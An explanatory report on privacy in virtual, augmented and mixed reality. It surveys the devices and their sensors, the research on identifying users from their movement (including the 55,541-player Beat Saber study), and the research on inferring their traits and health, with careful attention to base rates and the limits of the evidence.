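# AI in virtual, augmented and mixed reality: behavioural inference, surveillance and safeguards

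## What immersive devices record and who receives it

Extended reality (XR) covers virtual, augmented and mixed reality. A virtual reality headset replaces the wearer's whole view with a computer-generated one. Augmented reality leaves the real surroundings visible and lays text or images over them. Mixed reality headsets can do either, and can fix a virtual object to a real tabletop so that it stays in place while the wearer walks round it. *XR Market Grew 44.4% in 2025 as Smart Glasses Redefine the Category* (Ubrani and Llamas, 2026) defines smart glasses, a related category, as devices that resemble ordinary eyewear but contain audio, cameras and AI assistants, with or without a display. The term "immersive device" covers both headsets and smart glasses.

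All of these devices need sensors. A headset must track its wearer's head to draw the right picture, and an assistant that translates street signs needs images of them. The same data creates a privacy problem, because machine learning can sometimes use it to infer the wearer's identity, age or stress level. A camera worn on the face also records bystanders, who may not know the device is there.

### The devices people buy

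Most immersive devices now sold are glasses without a display. The research firm IDC counted 3.547 million immersive devices shipped worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, of which 2.494 million were display-less audio and camera glasses, according to TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026). Another 548,000 were virtual and mixed reality headsets, down 23.3% from a year earlier, and 505,000 were glasses with a display. The shift has been quick, with makers shipping about 2.7 million display-less glasses in all of 2024 and about 2.25 million in the first three months of 2026, according to IDC data reported in Computer Weekly's *XR market rewriting its own rules as smart glasses use surges* (2026).

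Other firms' totals differ, probably because they draw the category differently, but all of them put Meta far ahead. Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026, reported by Horne (2026), in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*, give Meta 94% of display-less AI glasses. Omdia's estimate, in Telecompaper's *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1*, is over 80% of 4.2 million AI glasses. Meta also shipped 89.6% of mixed reality headsets in the second quarter, by the count in IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights*. A single company's decisions about what to store therefore reach most new wearers. (These are shipments. They leave out the older headsets still in use, and some of the new devices will end up in drawers.)

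Valve launched its Steam Frame headset in September at $1,059 (Wilde, 2026, *Monday-morning surprise*). Samsung and Google have opened orders for camera glasses that start at $395 and become available on 10 December 2026 (Mehta, 2026, *You can finally pre-order Samsung's smart glasses with Android XR*). Meta has unveiled audio-only Ray-Bans that offer an AI assistant without a camera (Aouf, 2026, *Meta unveils lightweight VR glasses and camera-free AI glasses at Connect 2026*).

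The fullest review of what movement reveals about people is *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), by Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026). It covers 134 papers and includes only work on systems with visual displays, or on the kinds of movement data such systems use. Evidence about movement and gaze therefore comes mostly from headsets, which are a shrinking share of what people buy. The best-selling glasses, by contrast, raise questions mainly about cameras and microphones.

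### What the sensors put out

A sensor's output is often more specific than its name suggests. An eye camera, for example, provides pupil diameter as well as gaze direction.

| Sensor | Output | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensors (accelerometer and gyroscope) | Acceleration and speed of rotation | Headsets, hand controllers, most AI glasses |
| Outward cameras | Pictures of the room and the people in it; in headsets, also the data for working out position | Headsets; most AI glasses, commonly at 12 megapixels |
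| Hand controllers or hand tracking | Position and orientation of each hand, or a skeleton of finger joints | Headsets |
| Eye cameras | Gaze direction, fixations, rapid jumps between them (saccades), blinks, pupil size | Apple Vision Pro, Samsung Galaxy XR, Meta Quest Pro, Steam Frame |
| Face cameras or infrared sensors | Numbers for how far each part of the face has moved, such as an opening jaw | Vision Pro, Galaxy XR, Quest Pro |
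| Depth sensors | Distance to walls, furniture and objects | Some headsets and glasses |
| Microphones | The wearer's voice and sound nearby | Headsets; three to six in most AI glasses |
| Wristband | Electrical activity of the muscles, read as finger gestures | Meta Ray-Ban Display |

The most important record for headsets is the pose, a reading of where an object is and which way it points. A pose has six degrees of freedom, three for position (left–right, up–down, forward–back) and three for rotation (turning, nodding, tilting). Software often stores the rotation as four numbers whose squares must add up to one, so only three can vary freely and a pose usually takes up seven numbers. A headset takes a new reading for each frame it draws, commonly between 60 and 144 times a second. *Steam Frame Announced*, from Out of Games, lists the Steam Frame's display at 72 to 144 frames a second.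 The resulting stream is called motion telemetry. Tracking a head and two hands at 90 frames a second produces 3 × 7 × 90 = 1,890 numbers every second, or more than a million in ten minutes of play.

A headset needs head tracking to work, so a wearer could not turn it off and still use the product. People commonly turn their heads at 90 degrees a second. At that speed, if the headset drew the scene from a pose (the head's position and orientation) recorded a tenth of a second earlier, the picture would lag nine degrees behind the head, and a virtual table would appear to slide across the room whenever the wearer looked around. With no pose data at all, the whole scene would move with the wearer's head.

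That argument from necessity does not apply to every row of the table. Eye tracking lets a wearer select things by looking at them and reduces computation by allowing the headset to render sharply only where the eye points, but many headsets work without it. Glasses without a display have no scene to render, so they don't need continuous pose tracking. Their inertial sensors are used mainly to stabilise video and detect head gestures.

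### From the device to everyone else

Privacy researchers use "attacker" or "adversary" for any party, including a lawful company, that draws inferences the user did not agree to. Ibragimov and colleagues sort attackers into three kinds by their position along the data's route. None of them has to break into anything, because the data reaches them during ordinary use.

The platform, the company that controls the device, its operating system and its app store, is closest to the source of the data. Camera images and inertial readings exist inside the headset at full quality, and the operating system turns them into poses, gaze directions and hand skeletons. How much of this leaves the device depends on its design and company policy. A platform that wanted to exploit the data would have the best available, before any protective software had altered it, and might also control whether such software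 ran. But the platform's identity is public, which leaves it exposed to lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity.

An app requests data through an application programming interface (API), the set of functions that the operating system offers to outside software, and may receive only selected channels. A game normally gets head and hand poses at the full rate because it uses them to draw the scene. A shared game also sends poses to a server, which forwards them so that the other players' devices can move the right avatar. Whoever runs the server can log the stream, though developers may send fewer readings per second to save bandwidth. Other players see the avatar move, and any of them can film it and use keypoint estimation software, which finds the joints of a body in an image, to turn the video back into movement data. The clip may be short, filmed from a poor angle, or missing an arm that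 was behind the avatar's back. Ibragimov and colleagues group developers and fellow users together as real-time attackers. Both have worse data than the platform but are much harder to trace, because a wearer has no way of knowing who in a crowded virtual room was recording.

Other people obtain recordings afterwards, from research datasets, application logs or leaderboards. They need no headset and no contact with the wearer, and if the files are public it may be impossible to say who downloaded them. They are limited by what the recording lacks, such as eye data or a high sampling rate. Recordings are plentiful. One collection, drawn from public uploads, covers 105,000 users, and the best-known study of identification by movement used replays of the rhythm game *Beat Saber*.

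This scheme is a map of who could draw inferences. It gives no evidence that any particular platform, developer or player has done so.

Smart glasses with an assistant send pictures and speech, which a person can understand without any model. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence*, explain that current AI models are too demanding for the chips that fit in a spectacle frame, so light tasks run on the glasses and heavier ones go to a remote server. Some glasses keep a small low-power chip running to detect the wake word and head movement while the main processor sleeps. Samsung's glasses use the wearer's phone for the heavier work, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Samsung's first Android XR smart glasses finally have a launch window*. The data may also reach a company the wearer does not expect, because the maker of the glasses does not always run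 the AI. Yuan and colleagues list RayNeo's glasses as relying on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba. The three kinds of attacker cover threats to the wearer's own movement data, so they leave out bystanders in front of the camera.

### How a recording becomes an inference

The usual technique is supervised learning, which fits a model to examples labelled with the right answer. Suppose researchers have 100 people play a game in a headset on two different days. They cut the first day's recordings into stretches of a few seconds and label each with the player's number. A training program repeatedly runs the stretches through the model, compares each output with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. The researchers then feed in the second day's recordings, which were not used in training, and count how often the model's top answer is the right player.

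Ibragimov and colleagues point out that a model trained to identify participants from their movements can often learn to output their gender instead if gender labels replace the participant numbers. Inferring a trait therefore requires no new recordings and often no new learning method, which is why it is hard to collect movement data for one purpose only.

To identify someone, an attacker needs an earlier recording of that person to match against, but a model that predicts age can work on a stranger if it was trained on enough other people whose ages were known. A fair test of such a model must use people who were absent from the training data, since otherwise it may recognise individuals and output the ages recorded for them.

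An accuracy figure means little without knowing how accurate guessing would be. For identification, chance accuracy is one divided by the size of the candidate set, the group of people the system must choose from. Ibragimov and colleagues give the example of a system that is right half the time. This is no better than guessing when there are two candidates, but about 27,500 times better when there are 55,000, where chance is about 0.0018%. Differences in candidate set size make studies very hard to compare, and the same review found that tests of privacy protections used anywhere from 4 to 56,082 people, with a median of 61.

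When a program infers a trait, the baseline for judging its accuracy depends on how common each answer is. If 80% of a study's volunteers are men, a program that outputs "man" every time scores 80% without having learned anything. The problem is worse for rare conditions. A hypothetical test might catch 90% of people with an illness and wrongly flag 10% of people without it. If one person in a hundred is ill, then among 1,000 wearers the test would flag 9 of the 10 who are ill and 99 of the 990 who are not, so about 92% of those flagged would be healthy. An advertiser might not mind that error rate, but an insurer's customers would.

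### Five classes of inference

Ibragimov and colleagues group the information researchers have tried to extract from movement, including eye and face movement, into five classes. They count how many of 62 papers on attacks demonstrated each class. Some papers covered more than one.

- **Identity** (49 papers): recognising a person, or establishing that two accounts with different names and avatars belong to the same one.
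- **Demographics** (8): age, gender, race, income, education.
- **Health and physiology** (8): illnesses and impairments, and also bodily signals such as heart rate and breathing.
- **Mental and emotional state** (7): attention, stress, emotion, engagement.
- **Behaviour, intent and preference** (3): what someone is about to do, or is inclined to buy.

Claims about identity rest on dozens of studies, while claims about purchase intent rest on three. This difference reflects researchers' choices more than the relative risks. Ibragimov and colleagues suggest that identity draws attention because its security consequences are direct. Somebody with a leaked password could use movement data to find the victim's other accounts and try the password there. Identity is probably also easier to study, because every study already has a participant number for each volunteer, whereas a health label requires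 a questionnaire or a diagnosis.

The papers cover sensors just as unevenly. Forty of the 62 use head movement, 28 use the hands, 28 use the eyes, 3 use the whole body and 1 uses the face. Nearly half combine at least two sources, which can raise accuracy and also lets an attacker get round partial protection. If a headset blurs gaze data but not head movement, the attacker can still use head movement.

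### What is new compared with phones and the web

Much of this is old. Researchers were identifying people by their walk well before headsets were common. Phones have cameras, microphones and inertial sensors, and websites have long linked visits and guessed at visitors' interests. A platform usually doesn't need to analyse movement to identify its customers, because they have logged in. Identification by movement is most useful to parties who lack that login, such as an app developer or another player.

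The conditions for collecting movement data have changed more than the methods. Gait researchers had to film people outdoors, from a distance and in variable light, and volunteers were hard to recruit. A headset measures movement at the body, and its owner supplies hours of data by playing games. Refusing is also harder because a headset does not work without head poses, whereas a phone still works with location switched off and a browser mostly works without tracking cookies. A person can delete a cookie or open a new account, but a new avatar still moves the way its owner does. A shared virtual world also has to show each person's movements to the other people in the room, whereas web tracking happens largely out of sight between a visitor's browser and various companies.

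People have carried cameras in their pockets for two decades, but they generally have to hold up a phone to film. Smart glasses point the camera wherever the wearer looks and leave both hands free. They can also send what they record straight to an AI model, and some designs can do so continuously.

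## Identifying a person from head and hand movement

### Early experiments

People can recognise a friend by the way they walk, and in 1977 James Cutting and Lynn Kozlowski tested how little of the body a viewer needs to see. They taped reflective objects to six walkers, filmed them, and turned up the contrast on a television monitor until only points of light were visible. Friends who watched the moving points named the right walker 38% of the time, as Nair, Rosenberg and colleagues recount in *Truth in Motion* (2023). Random guessing would have been right about 17% of the time.

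A headset with two hand controllers records the position of only three points and which way each one faces. In 2020 Mark Roman Miller and colleagues at Stanford University tested whether that was enough to identify a person. They recorded 511 visitors to a science museum in San Jose as they watched 360-degree videos in a headset. With less than five minutes of training data per person, their model picked the right visitor 95% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the data, such as whether the head is more than 1.7 metres above the floor.

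The visitors mostly stood in one spot and looked around, which made their height easy to measure. Miller, Han and colleagues later explained in *A Large-Scale Study of Personal Identifiability of Virtual Reality Motion Over Time* (2023) that much of the model's accuracy came from height and the position of the controllers. With head rotation alone, accuracy fell from 95% to 20%. Nair, Guo and colleagues also point out in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (2023) that all of a visitor's recordings came from a single day. The experiment therefore left open whether the model identified people by how they move or mostly by their body measurements.

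### The Beat Saber study

Nair and colleagues studied a much larger group doing something more energetic, playing the game *Beat Saber*. Players use a virtual sabre in each hand to slice blocks that fly towards them in time with music. Some install BeatLeader, an add-on that posts their scores to a public leaderboard with a recording of their movements, so that others can check the scores are genuine. The leaderboard's administrators gave the researchers about 2.67 million recordings from 55,541 players in more than 40 countries. The researchers did not split any playing session between training and test data, so the two came from different days in almost every case.

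Decision trees need a fixed list of numbers, so the researchers first condensed each second of movement into such a list. The system tracked the head and two hands and recorded the pose of each as seven numbers, which gave 21 streams of data. For each stream, the software calculated the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation (a measure of how much the values vary), so the full list had 21 × 5 = 105 numbers. For example, if the headset moved between 1.62 and 1.70 metres above the floor during that second, the list included those heights as the minimum and maximum.

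These numbers depend on the task as well as the player. A long reach to the left might be a personal habit or a response to a block on the left. The researchers therefore centred each sample on the moment a sabre cuts a block, and added 22 numbers describing the block and the cut, including the block's position and the angle, speed and accuracy of the stroke. They also calculated the 105 movement numbers twice, for the second before the cut and the second after it, because people differ in how they swing into a block and how they follow through. Each two-second sample therefore has 232 numbers (105 + 105 + 22).

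A trial with 500 players measured what each addition contributed:

| What the model received | Numbers per sample | Correct from one sample | Correct from all of a player's test samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block and cut only | 22 | 14.8% | 43.8% |
| One second of movement | 105 | 80.1% | 96.6% |
| One second of movement, block and cut | 127 | 83.8% | 98.2% |
| The seconds before and after, block and cut | 232 | 93.2% | 100% |

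The model in this trial used gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds decision trees one after another and fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. The choice of method mattered a great deal, since a random forest given the same 232 numbers classified only 32.1% of single samples correctly.

Training time and memory grew with the square of the number of players, which made it difficult to go from 500 players to 55,541. The researchers estimated that one model for everybody would take more than a week to train and need nearly four terabytes of memory, so they split the players into ten groups of about 5,500 and trained a separate classifier on each. To identify the player in a recording, they ran all ten classifiers. The nine that had never been trained on that player still each produced a best match, but usually with a lower probability than the one trained on that player.

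They then shuffled the players into ten new groups, trained ten more classifiers, and added the logarithms of the two probabilities that each candidate received. This is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a candidate needs a good score in both rounds. Suppose the right player scores 0.6 both times. A player in another group who moves similarly might score 0.7 in the first round, but only 0.05 in the second if the shuffle puts both players in the same group and the classifier has to choose between them. The products are 0.36 and 0.035, so the right player ranks higher. A third layer of five classifiers specialised in sets of players whom the first two layers tended to confuse. The first two layers together were right 91.0% of the time, and the third raised this to 94.3%.

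The researchers trained the system on five minutes of movement per player. It picked the right person out of 55,541 in 48.45% of cases from a single two-second sample. Accuracy rose to 73.20% with ten seconds, 92.78% with a minute and 94.33% with 100 seconds. The right player was among the top three candidates in 97.25% of cases, which would help someone who could check a short list by other means.

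### Why height is not enough

Measuring information in bits shows how much of this could have come from body size. One bit halves a set of candidates, so three bits single out one person among eight (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). Singling out one player among 55,541 takes log₂ 55,541, or about 15.8 bits.

The eight most important features in the model were all indirect measures of height or arm length, such as the highest point the headset reached. Nair and colleagues estimate that together they supply about 12 bits of information, enough to tell apart roughly 4,000 people (2¹² = 4,096). Among 55,541 players, an average of about 14 would match on height and arm length, so an attacker with only those measurements would have to guess among them and would usually be wrong. The remaining 3.8 of the 15.8 bits needed to identify one player had to come from the rest of the recorded data, which was nearly all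 movement. Singling out one of the museum study's 511 visitors took only nine bits, so body measurements could have been enough there.

The 12 bits are an average. Most people are close to average height, so height narrows the candidates more for a very tall player than for one of ordinary height. Nair and colleagues attribute 73.9% of the model's information gain (a measure of how much each feature helps the trees separate players) to movement, 22.9% to fixed body measurements and 3.2% to the blocks. These percentages aren't shares of the 15.8 bits, because the features overlap. For example, the width of a player's swing depends partly on arm length.

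A neural network can identify people from movement data that gives no direct measure of their height or arm length. *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained on more than three hours of movement from each of the 500 *Beat Saber* players with the most recordings. The researchers then removed one kind of data after another. When only one of the four rotation numbers for the left hand was left, with no position data, the network still identified the right player from 30 seconds of play 84.23% of the time. Few people have three hours of recordings online, though, so this is close to a worst case.

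### Practised players and familiar names

The *Beat Saber* players were probably easier to identify than most headset owners. About 5,000 of them had uploaded 100 or more recordings, and the system identified these players more than 99.5% of the time. It was much less accurate for players with five or fewer. The amount of training data doesn't explain the gap, because the researchers used the same number of samples for everyone. They suggest that practice makes a player's movements more repeatable, which would make beginners harder to recognise.

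Differences in equipment may also have made people easier to identify. The researchers withheld the make of headset from the model, but tracking quality and the way a controller sits in the hand could still affect the recorded poses. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people became harder to identify after switching headsets. The collection covered more than 20 kinds of device, so some of the model's accuracy may come from recognising the device.

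A more serious limit is that every player in the test was already in the candidate set. The system had no way to answer "none of these", so it would have matched a stranger to one of the known players. Suppose a game has a million players and an attacker holds recordings of 55,541 of them. Out of 1,000 recordings of players chosen at random, about 56 would come from people in the attacker's collection. The system would identify about 52 of those correctly and misidentify the other 944 players, so roughly 95% of its answers would be wrong.

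An attacker could try to reduce the errors by discarding low-probability matches, and the *Beat Saber* results suggest this might work. A first-layer classifier was right 93.1% of the time when the player belonged to its group. Accuracy fell only to 90.2% when the system had to choose among the answers of all ten classifiers, nine of which had never been trained on the player, so those nine rarely produced the most confident match. But Nair and colleagues did not measure how many people from outside all ten groups would get past such a filter.

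Similarity learning handles new people better. It trains a model to convert each recording into a point in an abstract space, so that recordings of the same person land close together and those of different people land far apart. To add a new person, the attacker stores one more point, without retraining the model. If a recording lands far from every stored point, the system can report no match. *Versatile User Identification in Extended Reality using Pretrained Similarity-Learning* (2023) tests a model of this kind on people it was not trained on.

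Identification gets harder as the number of candidates grows, even when everyone in the set is known. Miller and colleagues recorded 232 university students in weekly virtual classes and tried to identify them in later weeks. On the same recordings, their model was right 32% of the time when choosing among all 232 students, but 52% of the time when choosing among only 30. This makes it more striking that Nair and colleagues got 94% with 55,541 candidates, more than 100 times as many as in the museum study. It also means that many real attacks would be easier than that experiment, such as a manager trying to work out which of 30 employees is behind an avatar.

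### Identification weeks later

The classroom recordings are also a good test of whether identification still works weeks later, because the students met once a week for eight weeks, at home, in sessions of about half an hour. They talked in groups, drew in the air and built things, which is closer to ordinary social VR than slicing blocks is. Miller and colleagues' model was right 67% of the time when it was trained and tested on different parts of the same sessions, but only 32% of the time when it was trained on the first six weeks and tested on the last two. A model trained on one session can pick up details that will be gone by the next, such as which chair a person sat in, how they held the controllers or how tired they were.

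Spreading the training data across more sessions mattered more than collecting more of it. One minute from each of four sessions gave better results than 30 minutes from each of two. Brief, frequent encounters with a person would therefore make them easier to identify than one long encounter.

A better model recovered much of the lost accuracy. Miller, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion*, applied a neural network to data from the same classes, using the 183 students who had been recorded most. They gave the network only speeds and accelerations, so it had no direct measure of height. It correctly identified 49% of students from five minutes of a later session and 78% from two full sessions. It identified every student correctly when the training and test data came from the same sessions and it could combine five minutes from each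 of eight weeks.

Recordings slowly become less useful to an attacker as they age. To measure this decline, the researchers used a score that does not depend on the number of candidates. It is the probability that the model ranks the right person above another person chosen at random, so 50% is chance. They estimate a score of 86.3% when the training and test sessions are one week apart and 74.4% when they are seven weeks apart. *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (2026) cites a separate field study in which accuracy fell from 86% to 71%, and suggests refreshing the stored recordings about every nine months.

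### Moving to another app

In *Truth in Motion*, Nair and colleagues compare movement with fingerprints. They cite tests from 2003 in which the best fingerprint readers could pick one person out of 10,000 with 90% accuracy, which would make movement the better identifier, though they acknowledge that fingerprint readers have improved since. A bigger difference is that movement, unlike a fingerprint, changes with what the person is doing.

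*Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications* (Baldoni, Benhamadi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four commercial games. Each game had 30 players, and each person played two of the games. The researchers trained models on the first eight minutes of play and tested them on the next two. Within a game, the best models identified players correctly about 80% of the time in *Medal of Honor* and *Cooking Simulator* and more than 95% of the time in *Beat Saber* and *Forklift Simulator*. Height again explained only part of the accuracy, since removing height differences from the data lowered it by at most about 11 percentage points.

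When the researchers trained models on one game and tested them on the other, none reached 30% accuracy. They did not publish the exact scores, so it is unclear whether any identifying patterns carried over between games, but an attacker would usually have named the wrong person. The researchers had deliberately chosen different games. Players drove a forklift sitting down in one and shot standing up in the other, so the models had few similar movements to compare.

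Identification accuracy seems to depend mainly on how similar the activity used for testing is to the activity used for training. In *BehaVR*, Jarin, Duan and colleagues (2023) had 20 people use 20 popular apps and grouped the apps by type, such as flight simulators, shooting games and social worlds. When they tested a model on an app it had not been trained on, accuracy was 70–100% if the training apps came from the same group and 5–40% if they came from a different one. Random guessing among 20 people gives 5%, so in the worst case the model did no better than chance.

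Newer models still struggle to identify people across apps. Schach, Rack and colleagues (2025), in *Motion-Based User Identification across XR and Metaverse Applications*, tested two leading approaches, including similarity learning, on recordings from several apps. In the journal version, they conclude that both approaches carry over poorly from one app to another and that the current risk of unwanted identification is limited, though they expect it to grow quickly as models improve (Schach, Rack and colleagues, 2026). *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* reports that an earlier system reached 78.5% accuracy across five games. That figure is hard to reconcile with Schach and colleagues' conclusion, and without knowing how alike the games were or how many people took part, it is weak evidence that the problem is solved. *MoSign* (2026), a proposal for authenticating anonymous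 avatars, also describes identification as reliable within one app and weak across apps.

These studies narrow the original claim. The *Beat Saber* result shows that an attacker can identify one person among tens of thousands by their movement, given earlier recordings of that person doing the same activity. It does not show that current software can recognise people by their movement across different activities.

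### More sensors

Extra sensors give an attacker more ways to identify someone. Jarin and colleagues used a Meta Quest Pro, which tracks the head, controllers, eyes, face and finger joints, and trained separate models for each source. Facial expressions and body movement worked best, and both reached 100% accuracy in many apps. They needed about 20 seconds of data to reach accuracies of up to 90%, while gaze needed about 50 seconds to reach 85%. An attacker who could combine data from several apps needed only about nine seconds on average. The models only had to distinguish between 20 people, so these results are weak evidence of how well a face sensor would identify someone among thousands.

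Baldoni and colleagues identified players without using sensor readings. A computer generated the game's images and streamed them to the headset, as cloud gaming services do from a distance. The amount of data in that stream depends on what the player is doing. Using only the size and timing of the data packets, the researchers identified the right player out of 30 more than 80% of the time in all four games. Adding packet data to movement data raised accuracy in *Medal of Honor* from 79% to 91%. Encryption normally hides what packets contain but not how large they are, so somebody watching the network might be able to identify players this way. They would need several minutes of earlier traffic from the same player in the same game.

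### What other players can see

In a shared virtual world, other players may be the people most likely to want to identify an anonymous user. How much they can learn depends on whether they can read the poses that the server forwards to their devices, as Nair and colleagues assume, or have to estimate the movement from video of the avatar, as *MoSign* assumes.

There is little direct evidence on whether people can be identified by watching their avatars. *Security and Privacy in Virtual Reality* (2022), a survey, describes an attack called ReAvatar, in which the attacker joins a VRChat session, watches a victim's avatar and compares its movements with those of known people. It was right 89.6% of the time, but with only six avatars and five users. According to Miller and colleagues, the attacker could also prompt useful movements by waving so that the victim waves back, or by asking the victim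 to throw a ball. This partly solves the problem of comparing movements from different activities, because the attacker can try to make a stranger repeat a movement already on file.

The classroom study gives a more realistic estimate. Miller and colleagues used head and hand positions as they appeared in the virtual room, including the jumps when a student teleported, to find out what another user could learn without interacting with anyone. They did not have to recover those positions from video, so someone filming an avatar from across the room would probably identify people less accurately.

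### Linking accounts

Many people in social VR use a made-up name and an avatar that looks nothing like them, and some keep several accounts. Linking two accounts with made-up names shows only that they belong to the same person. But if one account carries a real name, perhaps because its owner uses it for work, linking it to the others reveals who owns them too.

*Truth in Motion* describes a public figure who holds work meetings in VR under one account, plays rowdy games under a second and visits adult worlds under a third. Nair and colleagues write that any observer, or several working together, could quickly link all three. The later studies of different apps make that doubtful for now, because a meeting and a shooting game involve very different movements. Two accounts used for the same activity are much easier to link. A *Beat Saber* player who opens a second account and uploads recordings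 from it closely matches what the 55,541-player study tested. For somebody who mostly stands and talks, the classroom results are a better guide. They suggest that an attacker with hours of earlier recordings could pick the right person from 183 candidates between half and four-fifths of the time after a gap of a week or more.

The *Deep Motion Masking* study tested linking directly. Nair and colleagues trained a model to judge whether two 30-second recordings of different *Beat Saber* songs came from the same player, and it was right 92.8% of the time. Half of the test pairs really did match, however, which would almost never be true in practice. Suppose an attacker compares one account with 1,000 others, one of which belongs to the same person. If the model makes both kinds of error equally often, it will probably find the right account, but it will also flag about 72 wrong ones. (The researchers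 drew their training and test pairs at random from the same collection, so many players probably appeared in both, and the model might do worse on people it had never been trained on.)

An attacker can shorten that list with more recordings, or with ordinary clues such as voice, language, shared friends and the hours when an account is online. The person at greatest risk is therefore someone the attacker already knows. If someone changes accounts to get away from a former friend or partner, that person may have spent many hours with them in the same virtual rooms, could have recorded them there, and may have only a few new accounts to check.

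## Inferring traits and health from movement

Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test of whether movement reveals a stranger's traits, reported in *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*. They asked players of *Beat Saber*, the game used in the 55,541-player study, about their lives and then tried to predict the answers from the players' movements.

### Fifty questions about 1,006 players

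The researchers advertised their survey through BeatLeader, the leaderboard add-on, in April 2023, and 1,006 adults responded. The questions covered age, income, politics and health, as well as details such as footwear and room size. Players also let the researchers use up to 100 of their public recordings each.

From the answers, the researchers chose 50 attributes that they thought movement might reveal and reduced each to two groups. Marital status, for example, became "never married" against everything else. For quantities such as height, they usually left out people in the middle. The height test used only 191 of the 838 players who reported their height, so it mainly measured whether a model could tell short people from tall ones. A model would do worse on people who are neither, and most people are neither.

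For each attribute, the researchers trained a separate transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots. It received the first 1,024 frames of a recording, which last between 7 and 17 seconds at common headset frame rates. Each frame contained the usual 21 numbers for the head and hands. A transformer compares every frame with all the others, so it can detect patterns that last several seconds, such as the rhythm of a swing. It then reduces the recording to one number, which the software converts into one of two answers.

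Many of the groups were unequal in size (more than 80% of the respondents were male), so the researchers trained and tested every model on equal numbers from both groups. Random guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time. They also tested the models only on players who were not in the training data.

They measured accuracy in two ways, first for single recordings and then after averaging the model's outputs over all of a player's recordings:

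| Attribute | Correct from one recording | Correct from all of a player's recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Way of gripping the controllers | 85.9% | 91.7% |
| Height | 76.5% | 86.7% |
| Country | 60.3% | 81.7% |
| Age | 64.9% | 78.3% |
| Income | 55.0% | 68.8% |
| Playing while drunk or intoxicated | 55.9% | 64.0% |
| Sex | 56.5% | 63.0% |
| Any mental disability or condition | 52.6% | 63.0% |
| Any physical disability or condition | 54.5% | 62.0% |
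| Physical fitness | 54.2% | 55.0% |
| Colour blindness | 50.4% | 52.0% |

Movement predicted body size and grip well, but health only weakly. Per player, the results for fitness and colour blindness were indistinguishable from guessing. The health questions were also very broad. The one on mental disability asked whether a player had ever been diagnosed with any mental health condition, so a "yes" could mean autism or a bout of depression ten years earlier.

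Averaging over many recordings helps because random errors tend to cancel out, while a consistent tendency remains. Because they rely on this averaging, the headline figures describe keen players with dozens of recordings online. Somebody who had uploaded a single song would reveal much less.

### Significant results and accurate ones

Nair and colleagues count 41 of the 50 attributes as statistically significant at the level of players, meaning that guessing would rarely produce scores that high. A statistically significant result can still be far from accurate, because with enough tests even a tiny advantage over guessing becomes significant.

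The researchers tested the mental disability model, for example, on 10,000 recordings. Coin tosses would get about 5,000 right, seldom more than 100 above or below that. The model got about 5,260 right, which luck cannot plausibly explain, but it was still wrong 47% of the time. This comparison with chance overstates the certainty because it treats the recordings as independent, although each player supplied up to 100 of them. Counted by player, the model was right in 63 of 100 cases. Guessing would do that well less than 1% of the time, but with so few cases the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 53% to 72%.

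Guessing on 50 attributes would produce two or three significant results at the usual 5% threshold, and the researchers found 41. This strongly supports the overall finding that ordinary play reveals something about many traits. Individual results near the threshold are less certain. The researchers ran three to seven rounds of testing per attribute, with more rounds for most of the attributes that had weaker results. If they added rounds after seeing borderline scores, some of those results look stronger than they should.

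Nair and colleagues also warn that some of their results may come from hidden correlations. Marriage itself presumably doesn't affect how people move, but married players are older on average, and age does affect movement. Income could work similarly, since the models correctly predicted which headset a player owned 76.7% of the time, and people with expensive headsets probably earn more.

Even a company that doesn't care how a model guesses people's incomes should care where the guesses will fail. A model that guesses marital status by detecting age will tend to be wrong about a 45-year-old who never married, and one that relies on detecting headsets will stop working when people replace theirs.

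The 63% figure for sex is oddly low, given that men are taller on average and the height model did well. A determined attacker could probably do better. Nair and colleagues cite earlier laboratory experiments that reached 79% and 83% from people's movements by tracking more points on the body. They wanted one general method for every trait and did not look for the best model for each. Their data also included few women.

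### What 63% means for one person

The survey tests used equal groups, but most health conditions are uncommon, which makes a positive prediction less reliable. Suppose that 10% of people have a condition, and that a model is right 63% of the time both for people who have it and for people who don't. Among 1,000 wearers, the model would correctly flag 63 of the 100 who have the condition and wrongly flag 333 of the 900 who don't. About 16% of the 396 flags would therefore be correct.

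A flag raises the probability that someone has the condition from 10% to 16%. An employer or insurer who treated flagged people as ill would be wrong about five in every six of them, and would miss 37 of the 100 who were ill. A program that labelled everyone healthy would be right 90% of the time, far more often than the model. With only one recording per person, accuracy is 52.6% and 11% of flags would be correct, hardly better than the 10% expected from choosing people at random.

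The same model could still be valuable to an advertiser. Of 100 adverts sent at random, 10 would reach someone with the condition, compared with 16 of 100 sent to people the model flagged. The advertiser would reach nearly 60% more potential customers for the same spending, and each mistake would mean one irrelevant advert.

Weak predictions can also combine into a stronger one. Each flag from this model multiplies the odds that a person has the condition by 63/37, or about 1.7. The odds start at 1 to 9. Two flags from unrelated sources of the same quality would bring the probability to 24%, and five to 61%. But real sources are seldom unrelated. If five models all depend on age, five flags are evidence of little more than old age. Combining movement with purchases or search history would probably improve a prediction more than running five models on the same recording.

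### Puzzles that draw out the answer

Nair, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Privacy Risks of Adversarial VR Game Design*, built a game that, unlike *Beat Saber*, was designed to find out about its players. Fifty volunteers played what looked like an escape room set in an office building, where solving each puzzle opened the way to the next. Most of the puzzles were disguised tests, while a few rooms collected nothing useful and were there to make the others less conspicuous. In 10 to 20 minutes, the game gathered enough data to infer more than 25 attributes.

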